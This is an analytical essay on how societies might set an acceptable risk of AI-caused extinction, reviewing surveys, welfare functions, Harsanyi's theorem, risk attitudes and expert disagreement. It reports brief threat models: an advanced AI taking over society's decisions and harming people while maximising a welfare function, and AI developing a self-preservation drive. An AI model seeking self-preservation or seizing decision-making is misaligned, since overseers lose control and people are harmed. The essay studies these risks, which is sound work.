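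Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50 percent, whereas the median AI researcher had answered 5 percent to a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk on such a book are not typical. About an hour later, the audience's median had risen to around 70 percent. This overstates the change because the answer options were 20 points wide, and the average rose by only 6 points. But among those who had heard little about the subject before, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, so newcomers' views on AI risk may be quite easy to change.

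People can also refuse to accept a risk without worrying much about it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 70 percent of US adults wanted AI regulated, while 72 percent worried about it little or not at all in daily life. In a 2025 Roy Morgan poll, only a quarter of Australians said AI poses a risk of human extinction within 20 years (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*). Far more Australians want AI to be as safe as air travel.

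The public does not seem to be strict because it overestimates the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Members of the public gave it a 35 percent chance, experts 62 percent and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) 70 percent. If the public came to share the experts' view, its opposition would more likely grow than shrink.

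## Adding up different limits with a welfare function

Half of the Australians in the SARA survey would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and the rest might accept it, but the same policy applies to everyone. A welfare function can combine their limits into one social threshold, the highest risk at which society should still go ahead. The threshold depends heavily on which function is chosen, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

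The same three people, aged 20, 40 and 75, have 60, 40 and 10 years left and would each gain 20 years if AI succeeded. Their own thresholds are 25, 33 and 67 percent.

| Rule | Highest risk society would accept |
|---|---|
| Judge by the worst possible outcome | 0% |
| Unanimity | 25% |
| Majority vote (median threshold) | 33% |
| Utilitarian sum | 35% |
| Simple average of thresholds | 42% |
| Judge by the worst-off person's prospects | 67% |

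Unanimity gives everyone a veto, so the most cautious person sets the limit. This can work for three people, but among eight billion there will always be someone whose limit is zero, such as a worker who expects AI to leave them poorer, so unanimity would rule out advanced AI. It also favours the status quo, because holding back doesn't require the 75-year-old's consent.

### The utilitarian sum

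For a utilitarian, total expected welfare is ΣV0 without AI, where Σ means "add this up over everyone", and (1 − x) × ΣV1 with it. The two are equal when

x = 1 − ΣV0/ΣV1

The three people have 110 years left between them without AI and 170 if it succeeds, so the threshold is 1 − 110/170, or about 35 percent.

This is the formula for one person with totals in place of individual values, but it is also a weighted average of the individual thresholds. One person's gain from success, V1 − V0, equals their threshold multiplied by V1. Adding up these gains and dividing by ΣV1 gives

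x = Σ(V1 × own threshold)/ΣV1

Each person therefore counts in proportion to how valuable their life would be after AI succeeds. The 20-year-old, who would have 80 years, gets 47 percent of the weight, the 40-year-old 35 percent and the 75-year-old 18 percent. The result is lower than the simple average because the most cautious person counts most.

The result can easily go the other way. In this example, the person with the most valuable life after success also has the most to lose, but V1 can also be large because AI greatly improves someone's life. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and AI would do nothing for the first but make the second's life ten times as good. Their thresholds are 0 and 90 percent, and the utilitarian threshold is 1 − 80/440, or 82 percent. Society could then expose the first person to a four-in-five chance of death for no benefit to them.

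A utilitarian can reply that real gains are rarely so lopsided. For an average American with a gamma of 2, money alone could not create a gap this wide, so the gap would have to come from health or extra years. But smaller versions of the problem are common. At a risk of 35 percent, the 20-year-old's expected remaining life falls from 60 years to 52 and the 40-year-old's from 40 to 39, while the 75-year-old's rises from 10 to just over 19. The utilitarian sum rises very slightly even though two of the three people lose.

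### Judging by the worst-off

Maximin means choosing the option whose minimum is highest. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose this rule behind a "veil of ignorance", where they decide how society should work without knowing who they would be in it.

Maximin is often considered a cautious rule, but it can allow the most risk here because the person with the worst prospects also has the fewest years to lose. That person is the 75-year-old, who has only 10 years left. Developing AI changes that to an expected (1 − x) × 30 years, where x is the risk of catastrophe, which is an improvement as long as x is below 67 percent. Near that limit, the 20-year-old's expected remaining life has fallen from 60 years to 27, but this is still more than the 75-year-old has, so maximin gives the loss no weight.

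The result depends heavily on how we define "worst-off". If we count whole lives instead of remaining years, the three can expect to reach 80, 80 and 85 without AI, so the 75-year-old is the best-off. The maximin limit is then 25 percent, because any higher risk would bring the 20-year-old's expected lifespan below 80. A prioritarian rule, which gives extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else, would give a limit between 35 and 67 percent when applied to remaining years. Bostrom similarly finds that prioritarian weights favour an earlier launch.

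A different version of maximin ranks choices by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. In this model, the worst outcome of going ahead with AI is that everyone dies at once, while the worst outcome of holding back is that the oldest person lives only another 10 years. Any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, is then too much. But this result depends on the model leaving out every other danger. A nuclear war or an asteroid could also kill everyone in a world without advanced AI. If the model included such dangers, the worst outcome would be the same either way, and the rule would rank the two choices equally. The rule also gives a patient no reason to prefer a careful surgeon to a careless one, since the patient could die with either.

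The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, but with ordinary probabilities. An observer has an equal chance of being any of the three people and wants the best expected life. The observer can expect about 37 more years without AI and (1 − x) × 57 with it, so would accept a risk of up to 35 percent, the same limit as the utilitarian one. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Rawls objected to the equal probabilities, to the use of expected utility and, more basically, to representing ignorance with probabilities at all. Someone could accept one of these objections without the others, so positions between 35 percent and maximin are possible.

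### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does not need a veil of ignorance. His aggregation theorem of 1955 has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. The Pareto principle holds. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

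It follows that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities, in which everyone's weight is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the core of the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, and some fruit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both or neither of them get fruit in one gamble, and which one of them gets fruit in another. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting fruit in both gambles, so each is indifferent between the gambles. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too. If we set the value of neither getting fruit at zero, expected utility then implies that the value of both getting fruit equals the value of only Ann getting fruit plus the value of only Bob getting fruit.

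Harsanyi's theorem doesn't give a single limit on AI risk, because its premises don't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Any set of positive weights gives a social threshold between the lowest and highest individual ones, which in the example are 25 and 67 percent. Equal weights on years of life give 35 percent. If we rescale everyone's utility so that death is 0 and life after success is 1, equal weights give the simple average of 42 percent. (Mongin and Pivato mention this kind of rescaling under the name "relative utilitarianism".) Choosing the weights means comparing different people's utilities, which some economists think is impossible.

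But the theorem does rule out society having an attitude to risk of its own. Suppose all three people would accept a 10 percent risk, but a government refuses it on the grounds that nobody should gamble with humanity's survival. The government would be denying all three something they want. Any concern they have for humanity's survival is already part of their utilities and has already lowered their thresholds, so the government would be counting it twice. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, show the same thing with a utilitarian planner who decides how much to spend on reducing a danger. The best amount depends on the expected number of deaths, not on whether they would all come at once.

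### Objections to the premises

The first premise is false as a description of how people behave. Rheinberger and Treich cite an analysis of almost 18,000 choices between gambles for money, in which roughly 80 percent of 448 people departed significantly from weighting outcomes by their probabilities. A defender can answer that the theorem is about what is good for people, not what they choose, which is how Greaves reads it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. This answer is reasonable, but if people's choices don't settle what is good for them, someone else has to judge how much risk is good for them, and applying the theorem no longer simply means respecting what they want.

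The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients are equally ill and there is medicine for only one. Most people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give it to the first patient. But if society thinks it equally good for either patient to recover, expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one. The usual reply is to treat fairness as part of the outcome, so that recovering after a fair draw is better than recovering through favouritism. This preserves the premise, but if we can add anything to the description of an outcome, the premise no longer rules out much. The objection matters little for extinction itself, because everyone faces the same chance of death, but it matters more for how people share the gains.

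The Pareto principle may be the weakest of the three premises when people disagree about the facts, even though it looks like the safest. Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people differ both in what they value and in how likely they think the outcomes are, the premises contradict each other, unless the two never agree on any choice. One way out, which Greaves also describes, is for society to defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, and to use one estimate of the danger for everybody. That brings back the weighted sum, but society might then reject a plan that everyone favours if it thinks they favour it because of a mistake.

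Egalitarians object to the Pareto principle for a different reason. Suppose AI is certain to make half of humanity rich and the other half poor, and nobody knows who will be in which half. Everyone might want to take the chance, even though we know in advance that half of them will regret it. Some philosophers would therefore apply the Pareto principle to known outcomes but not to gambles. The drawback is that society would sometimes refuse a gamble that everyone wants to take.

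The economist Amartya Sen accepted the premises for the sake of argument but questioned what they prove. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, and they may not measure well-being. If each extra unit of well-being adds less utility than the last, adding up utilities gives priority to the worse-off, which makes the result prioritarian instead of utilitarian. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem then implies that anyone who thinks it wrong to stake a decent life on a double-or-nothing bet must also care about inequality between people, and to the same degree.

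Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" probably never had an exact scale before decision theory supplied one, which would make the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". For AI risk, the dispute matters only when we compare different people's utilities to set the weights. It doesn't affect how we calculate each person's threshold, because a threshold depends on which gambles are worth taking, and the theorem's utilities are the right ones for that.

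Many people seem to treat risk and inequality differently. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) compares participants' attitudes to gambles with their own lives and to inequality across a society. It finds that 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. The two attitudes would have matched if participants had thought of society as a lottery over whose place they would take. Some would not accept any gamble for society that involved death, whatever the possible benefits.

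This suggests that a planner who followed Harsanyi's theorem would take risks that many people don't want anyone to take on society's behalf. It doesn't refute Harsanyi, because people's intuitions about society may be inconsistent with their intuitions about themselves.

### Weights that follow money

Economists sometimes weight people's utilities so that an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it. The best known of these weights are Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar adds very little to a rich person's utility, so their utility gets more weight than a poor person's.

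Some climate models that divide the world into regions, such as RICE, use Negishi weights. With equal weights, the best policy in such a model would include enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which would overshadow the question of how much to cut emissions. Negishi weights let modellers take today's distribution of income as given.

We can apply them to the three people from earlier, who consume $4,000, $40,000 and $400,000 a year and have log utility and a v of 3.7, 6 and 8.3. Suppose AI either kills all three or multiplies their incomes by 55, which would add 4 to the value of a year of each person's life. Individually, they would accept a risk of death of up to 52, 40 and 33 percent, respectively.

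With log utility, Negishi weights are proportional to consumption, so the richest person gets 90 percent of the total weight.

| Who gains from AI | Threshold with equal weights | Threshold with Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 33% |
| Only the richest | 18% | 31% |

With the weights, society does roughly what the richest person wants. When everyone gains, the weights make society more cautious, because rich people have less use for extra money. When only the richest person gains, the weights make society accept much more risk, even though the other two people would risk their lives and gain nothing.

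The justification from climate models does not carry over well to a risk of extinction. Keeping the distribution of income fixed may be a sensible simplification when the costs and benefits are mostly money. Here the main harm is death, and under Negishi weights, losing a year of the rich person's life counts as about 225 times as bad as losing a year of the poor person's. A model that adds up how many dollars people would pay to avoid a risk has a similar bias, though it is less obvious because the weights are implicit.

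### When population size counts

Growiec and Prettner consider which welfare function an advanced AI might maximise if it took over society's main decisions. The Benthamite version uses total utility, so a larger population is better. The Millian version uses average utility, so population size doesn't matter. The Rawlsian version counts only whoever consumes least. They combine all three in one formula, with one parameter for aversion to inequality and another for how much population size matters.

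A very powerful AI would create different worlds under the three functions. A Benthamite AI might create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. A Millian one might limit births or even kill people to raise average welfare. A Rawlsian one would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an AI with broadly human goals could seriously harm many people, since its welfare function could not match everyone's own.

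Population size also changes how much risk is worth taking in the first place. If the population is growing and every person counts, later years matter more because more people will be alive in them. In the model, this has exactly the same effect as subtracting the population growth rate from the discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 1 percent a year, AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent, and the population grows by 0.8 percent a year, which is close to today's rate. Growiec and Prettner's results then imply these thresholds:

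| Gamma | Average utility (Millian) | Total utility (Benthamite) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.08% |

With a gamma of 1, counting future people makes the gamble more attractive, because faster growth keeps adding to their welfare. With a gamma of 1.5, counting them makes the gamble less attractive. Ordinary growth would eventually bring them close to the most utility that money can provide, so AI would add little to their welfare, and extinction would eliminate all of it.

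The tiny thresholds in the second row deserve some suspicion. In the example that Growiec and Prettner highlight, with a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts a risk of only 0.28 percent. Jones's model gave 4.9 percent for someone with a higher gamma, who should accept less risk. The main reason for the difference appears to be that Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. On that scale, people already have more than 99 percent of all the utility that money could ever bring. If survival cost $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9 percent.

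### Letting the majority decide

Voting avoids the problem of weights because nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose people vote on a risk limit, and society develops AI only if the danger is below it. Each person most prefers a limit equal to their own threshold. Moving the limit further from that threshold, in either direction, can only add cases in which society does the opposite of what they want. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

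When everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median threshold beats every other proposal in a head-to-head vote. In the example, the median is the 40-year-old's 33 percent. The two older people would vote down 25 percent in favor of it, and the two younger people would vote down 50 percent. Among SARA's respondents, the winning limit would be at most about 1 percent for the benefits on offer.

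The result holds only if the proposals differ in one respect. If people vote on both the risk limit and how to share the gains, there may be no stable winner, because one majority can prefer proposal A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Preferences may also fail to be single-peaked if the vote is about how far to develop AI. If the dangers come before most of the benefits, as Jones thinks they might, a voter could reasonably rank never starting first, going all the way second, and stopping halfway last.

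A majority vote also ignores how much each person has at stake. If a second 40-year-old replaces the 75-year-old, the thresholds are 25, 33 and 33 percent. At a true risk of 32 percent, the two 40-year-olds vote to go ahead and each gains 0.8 years of expected life, while the 20-year-old loses 5.6 years. A utilitarian would refuse, because the threshold for the group as a whole is 30 percent, but the vote passes two to one and would still pass if the 20-year-old stood to lose 50 years.

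## When attitudes to risk and estimates of danger differ

Outcomes for the three people aged 20, 40 and 75 were easy to add up because the calculation measured their lives in years, and a year can count the same whoever lives it. People who differ in gamma have no such common unit, so a planner has to choose a scale for comparing their utilities, and that choice can decide how much risk society accepts. Disagreement about the danger causes a separate problem, since everyone may approve of a plan only because some of them are wrong about the odds.

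### No common scale

Suppose Ana has a gamma of 1, Ben has a gamma of 2, and each consumes $40,000 a year. In the standard formula, a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1/c for Ana and 1/c² for Ben, where c is their current consumption. If we measure c in dollars, an extra dollar adds 40,000 times as much utility for Ana as for Ben. If we measure it in cents, the ratio is 4 million, and if we measure it in units of $40,000, the two gain equally. Changing the unit doesn't change what either of them would choose, so their behaviour can't show which comparison is right.

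The difficulty doesn't arise when everyone has the same gamma, because a change of unit then multiplies everyone's gains by the same factor. But it affects Jackson and Yariv's formula for a group's combined gamma. When today's consumption was set at 1, the combined gamma for two people with gammas of 1 and 3 was 2. With the same weights and consumption measured in dollars, it would be almost exactly 1, so the more cautious person would have almost no effect on it.

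One remedy is to fix two points on everybody's scale, with death at 0 and either today's life or life after success at 1. If today's life is 1, life after success is worth 1.33 to the 20-year-old, 1.5 to the 40-year-old and 3 to the 75-year-old. These add up to 5.83, compared with 3 for their lives today, so the social threshold is 1 − 3/5.83, or 49 percent. If life after success is 1 instead, the social threshold is the simple average of their own thresholds, 42 percent.

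A gap of seven points may not seem serious. But now add a fourth person, who would accept a risk of 99.9 percent. (A 75-year-old with ten years left would do so if they expected Bostrom's 1,400 years, each ten times as good as a year now.)

| Value set at 1 (death is 0) | Three people | With the fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| Today's life | 49% | 99.6% |
| Life after success | 42% | 56% |

If present life is set at 1 for each person, the newcomer's life after success is worth 1,000 and outweighs everyone else's. Setting life after success at 1 prevents this, because nobody can then contribute more than 1. But it also values the newcomer's present life at a thousandth of their future one, and at less than a five-hundredth of the 20-year-old's present life, which is hard to defend. Harsanyi's theorem permits both scales because it allows any positive weights.

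### Risks that people can trade

Economists have one good argument for treating a varied group as a single agent. In 1968 Robert Wilson studied syndicates, groups whose members share the proceeds of a gamble, as partners in an oil well do. If they agree on the odds and divide the gains and losses efficiently, the group acts like one agent whose tolerance for risk is the sum of the members' tolerances. A person's tolerance here is their consumption divided by their gamma.

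Suppose two people have $40,000 each and gammas of 1 and 3. Someone offers them a coin toss that wins $11,000 or loses $9,000. Each would refuse it alone. But if the bolder one takes three-quarters of the win or loss and the cautious one takes a quarter, both are better off accepting. Together they behave like an agent with a gamma of about 1.5, so they are bolder as a pair than their average gamma of 2 would suggest.

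A bold person and a cautious one can't divide a shared risk like AI catastrophe between them, because no contract can give the bold person more of it and the cautious person less. Insurance doesn't help either, because after extinction there is nobody to pay or collect. The cautious person could still sell shares in AI companies to the bold one, but that changes only what each stands to gain if they survive.

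A representative agent with the average gamma therefore gets no support from Wilson's result. Where people can share a risk, the average is too cautious, and where they can't, there is no reason to expect one gamma to stand for them all. The error can be huge. Suppose half of a population has a gamma of 1 and the other half a gamma of 2. For growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner get thresholds of 45 percent and about 0.001 percent. For the average gamma of 1.5 they get 0.28 percent, which is about 160 times too low for the first half and 240 times too high for the second. (The two small figures are probably too small anyway, because of how the model measures subsistence.)

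Growiec and Prettner, who admit that they don't know how such differences would combine, call the whole subject "an uncharted territory".

### Choosing for other people

If there is no neutral way to blend people's attitudes to risk, society could pick one attitude and justify the choice. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

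Buchak's main example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would bring great relief for a spasm but intense pain for a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. People may choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks we should choose ice for the acquaintance, unless we know they would take the risk or a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She contrasts this with buying someone ice cream, where most people's preference for chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate. The fact that most people would take a risk is no reason to impose it on a stranger when a sizeable minority would not take it.

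"Cautious" here describes how a person weights probabilities, whereas gamma describes how much people value outcomes. Buchak adds a risk function, r(p), which is the weight a person gives to a benefit with probability p. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has r(p) = p, but for a cautious person with r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of a benefit counts for only 25 percent of its value. Going ahead with AI is worth r(1 − x) × V1. With r(p) = p², the woman who rated her present life at 60 and a successful AI future at 80 would accept a risk of up to 13 percent instead of 25.

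Some caution is unreasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of a car accident. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, which is to give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. If r(p) is a power of p, the woman's threshold at that limit is about 10.5 percent, and the 40-year-old's threshold for 20 more years of life falls from 33 percent to about 14.5 percent.

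This is still far more than the 1 percent that half of SARA's respondents refused. The 40-year-old would refuse 1 percent only if they cared more than a trillion times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. So this kind of caution, within Buchak's limits, can't explain the survey responses.

Buchak writes about how to distribute benefits. Behind a veil of ignorance, a cautious person worries about turning out to be one of the worse-off, and so gives them extra weight without ignoring everyone else, a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. When everyone shares a risk, though, caution about who one will turn out to be raises the social threshold, while caution about the risk itself lowers it. Suppose an observer who might be any of the three people uses r(p) = p². If they apply it only to who they will turn out to be, the threshold rises from 35 to 44 percent,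 because the 75-year-old has the fewest years left and the most to gain in proportion. If they also apply it to the chance of extinction, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

### Replies to Buchak

That last step goes beyond Buchak's paper, which considers only policies with certain outcomes. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that extending the method to uncertain policies can override the unanimous preferences of rational people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example. Two policies have the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits, and differ only in which benefits go to Ann and which to Bob. With a cautious risk function, both Ann and Bob can prefer the first policy. But someone behind the veil, who might be either of them, would be indifferent between the two. If the second policy came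 with a tiny bonus, that person would choose it against both Ann's and Bob's wishes.

Buchak also assumes, without argument, that people behind the veil can compare everyone's utilities, so the scaling problem remains. She takes a second assumption from Harsanyi, which is that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her defence of the theory depends on this second assumption.

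A more practical objection is that the rule is too strict. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object. He says a person can reasonably be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power, yet a government may build nuclear power stations if the vast majority want them. He would give cautious people extra weight but no veto. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and if the leader falls, they all fall. Five would go on and three would turn back. The leader can't consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

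Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight, since people can also complain that a decision was too timid. They think the climbing case is more naturally explained by the leader's duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. If their explanation is right, people's lack of consent to AI risk matters more than how cautious they are.

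### When caution favours extinction

Extinction is the worst outcome in all these calculations, so more caution means accepting less risk of it. Pettigrew shows that if some futures are worse than extinction, more caution can mean accepting a higher risk of extinction.

In one model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long happy future and a 1 in 10 million chance of a long miserable one. Each would last a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time, and the misery would be as bad as the happiness is good. There is a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century, and most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. Under expected utility theory, the happy future has 100 times the weight of the miserable one because it is 100 times as likely, so survival is well worthwhile.

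Now suppose that r(p) = p^1.5, a moderate degree of caution at which an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain. This gives less weight to a tiny chance of something wonderful and more to a tiny chance of something terrible, so the weight of the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million and that of the miserable future rises to about 15 in 100 million. Misery now outweighs happiness, so a charity that worked for a painless end to humanity would be a better cause than one that tried to prevent extinction.

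Pettigrew presents this as a problem for people who combine concern for the very long future with a duty to maximise total happiness, not as a recommendation. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what to conclude from it. The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. With an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future a few times better, but with an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold improvement is not enough.

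Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious that person is, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better done by making a good future more likely than by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that extinction could be painless and voluntary, since everyone would have to stop having children. Trying to cause extinction by other means, such as war, might make a miserable future more likely.

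Mogensen questions whether Pettigrew's argument respects people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have r(p) = p², so the toss is worth only 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. But a planner who adds up welfare before considering risk would toss the coin, because the total is certain to be 11 instead of 10. To respect the two people's attitudes, the planner would have to work out what the gamble is worth to each of them before adding up. That procedure may not work when our choices affect who will exist, as they do over a billion years. Because Pettigrew's argument adds up welfare first, Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's attitudes cannot justify it.

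Pettigrew discusses a similar conflict and argues that his theory does not cause it. Whenever people differ in their attitudes to risk, they can face a choice in which they all prefer the option that is certain to produce less total welfare.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Unanimous approval is even less reliable when people disagree about the facts. Suppose two rival countries are deciding whether to race to build advanced AI. Both put the chance that it kills everyone at 20 percent. If they survive, the winner's welfare will be 160 and the loser's 80, compared with 100 for each today. Each country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so each expects

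0.8 × (0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 80) = 115

This is more than 100, so both approve. But their chances of winning can't add up to 160 percent. If we pool their estimates and give each an even chance, each can expect only 0.8 × 120 = 96, and both should refuse. Overconfidence about winning has raised the highest risk each country will accept from 17 to 31 percent, even though they agree about the danger.

People sometimes agree on what to do only because they hold beliefs that can't all be true. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Under the Pareto principle, society should still do what they agree on.

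Pessimism can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risk of extinction is only 5 percent, but each country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of losing the race. Each expects 91 and refuses, although at even odds each could expect 114. The same might happen within a country if most workers expected to lose from AI and most of them were wrong.

### Repairing the Pareto principle

A society could combine its members' beliefs into one estimate of the odds, combine their values into one welfare function, and then maximise expected welfare. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that any such procedure can override a preference that every member shares, unless it adopts one member's beliefs and values and ignores everyone else's. The two countries' agreement, for example, depended on both of their estimates of who would win, and any single estimate contradicts at least one of them.

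Most repairs therefore weaken the Pareto principle. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) apply it only to choices whose outcomes depend on events that everyone considers equally likely. Society then doesn't have to follow the two countries' agreement, because they disagree about who will win. Under this weaker principle, society's welfare function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If society gives the countries' welfare equal weight, the total for the race is 0.8 × (160 + 80) = 192, whatever weights it gives their beliefs. The total for holding back is 200, so society rejects the race.

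Gilboa and Schmeidler later proposed a different test with Larry Samuelson. Unanimity counts only if everyone would gain under a single set of odds. The race fails this test because each country would need at least a 56 percent chance of winning to benefit, and they can't both have that.

To avoid choosing between people's beliefs, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014) reject a plan if it lowers total welfare according to each person's beliefs and every weighted average of them. The race fails this test too, because total welfare is 192 whoever is likelier to win.

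These repairs work less well when the dispute is about extinction itself. Suppose one adviser agrees with LeCun that the chance is 0.01 percent and another agrees with Hinton that it is 50 percent. Their equal-weighted average is about 25 percent, but their geometric mean, which Aaronson used for his own estimate, is below 1 percent. A society with a threshold of 5 percent would stop if it used the ordinary average and go ahead if it used the geometric mean. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem supports the ordinary average but doesn't fix the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much to trust each adviser. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's test needs no weights, but it gives no answer here because going ahead is better according to one adviser and worse according to the other.

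### When people profit from disagreement

Disagreement can also make people less willing to pay for safety. In *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2018) model an economy with two equally large groups of voters. Optimists think economic disasters are rare, and pessimists think they are more common. The gap between the two views matches the spread of professional growth forecasts. Baker and colleagues calculate the highest permanent consumption tax that both groups would accept to eliminate disasters.

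If everyone held the same beliefs, they would give up 55.7 percent of consumption. With disagreement, the figure falls to 38.1 percent, or 33.8 percent if one group can't compensate the other for its support. The last figure is about 40 percent lower than the first. (The model is fitted partly to stock-market returns, which imply a great fear of disasters, so the proportions are more informative than the levels.)

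Baker and colleagues divide the 40 percent into three parts. About 17 points come from private insurance, which pessimists buy from optimists and which makes a public remedy seem less necessary. Another 15 come from speculation, because both sides expect to profit from betting against each other and would lose that opportunity if disasters ended. The remaining 8 come from the lack of compensation. Optimists and pessimists may both support a policy they expect to do harm overall, if they disagree enough about its effects and each side expects to win the resulting bets.

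The insurance effect should not carry over to extinction, for the same reason that syndicates can't share that risk. Speculation might carry over, because people can bet on who will gain from AI if humanity survives. The two racing countries are in effect making such a bet, and each would see a ban on the race as losing a prize it expected to win. In the paper's model, support for prevention jumps after a disaster because optimists lose money and pessimists gain influence, but this would happen too late if the disaster were extinction.

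### Why experts disagree about the danger

The best way to pool estimates depends partly on why people disagree. If some people know less, society should give their estimates less weight, and the gap might close as they learn more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

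The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will seek things like self-preservation and resources whatever their final goals are. Of all the experts, 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Still, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

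Field suggests that clearer explanations of these concepts would help. They might, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most worried experts were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that the worried experts need to learn more. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

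In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

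If that pattern is typical, teaching experts more about today's systems may not bring their estimates much closer. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also produced little agreement. But the podcast guests mostly discussed how dangerous AI is. Someone can call extinction unacceptable and still accept a 5 percent chance of it, so the guests could differ much more in how much risk they would take than their arguments suggest.

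## Why it matters that everyone would die together

Even if everyone agreed about the odds and had the same attitude to risk, society would still have to decide whether a risk that everyone dies together is worse than an equal risk to each person separately. Each person faces a 1 percent risk of death whether there is a 1 percent chance that all eight billion people die or a certainty that 80 million people, chosen at random, die. The expected number of deaths is also 80 million in both cases. A purely selfish person would have no reason to prefer either, nor would a utilitarian who counts only people alive today.

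Separate risks are almost the same as a certain loss of the expected number of lives. If eight billion people each faced an independent 1 percent risk of dying, the death toll would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 80 million.

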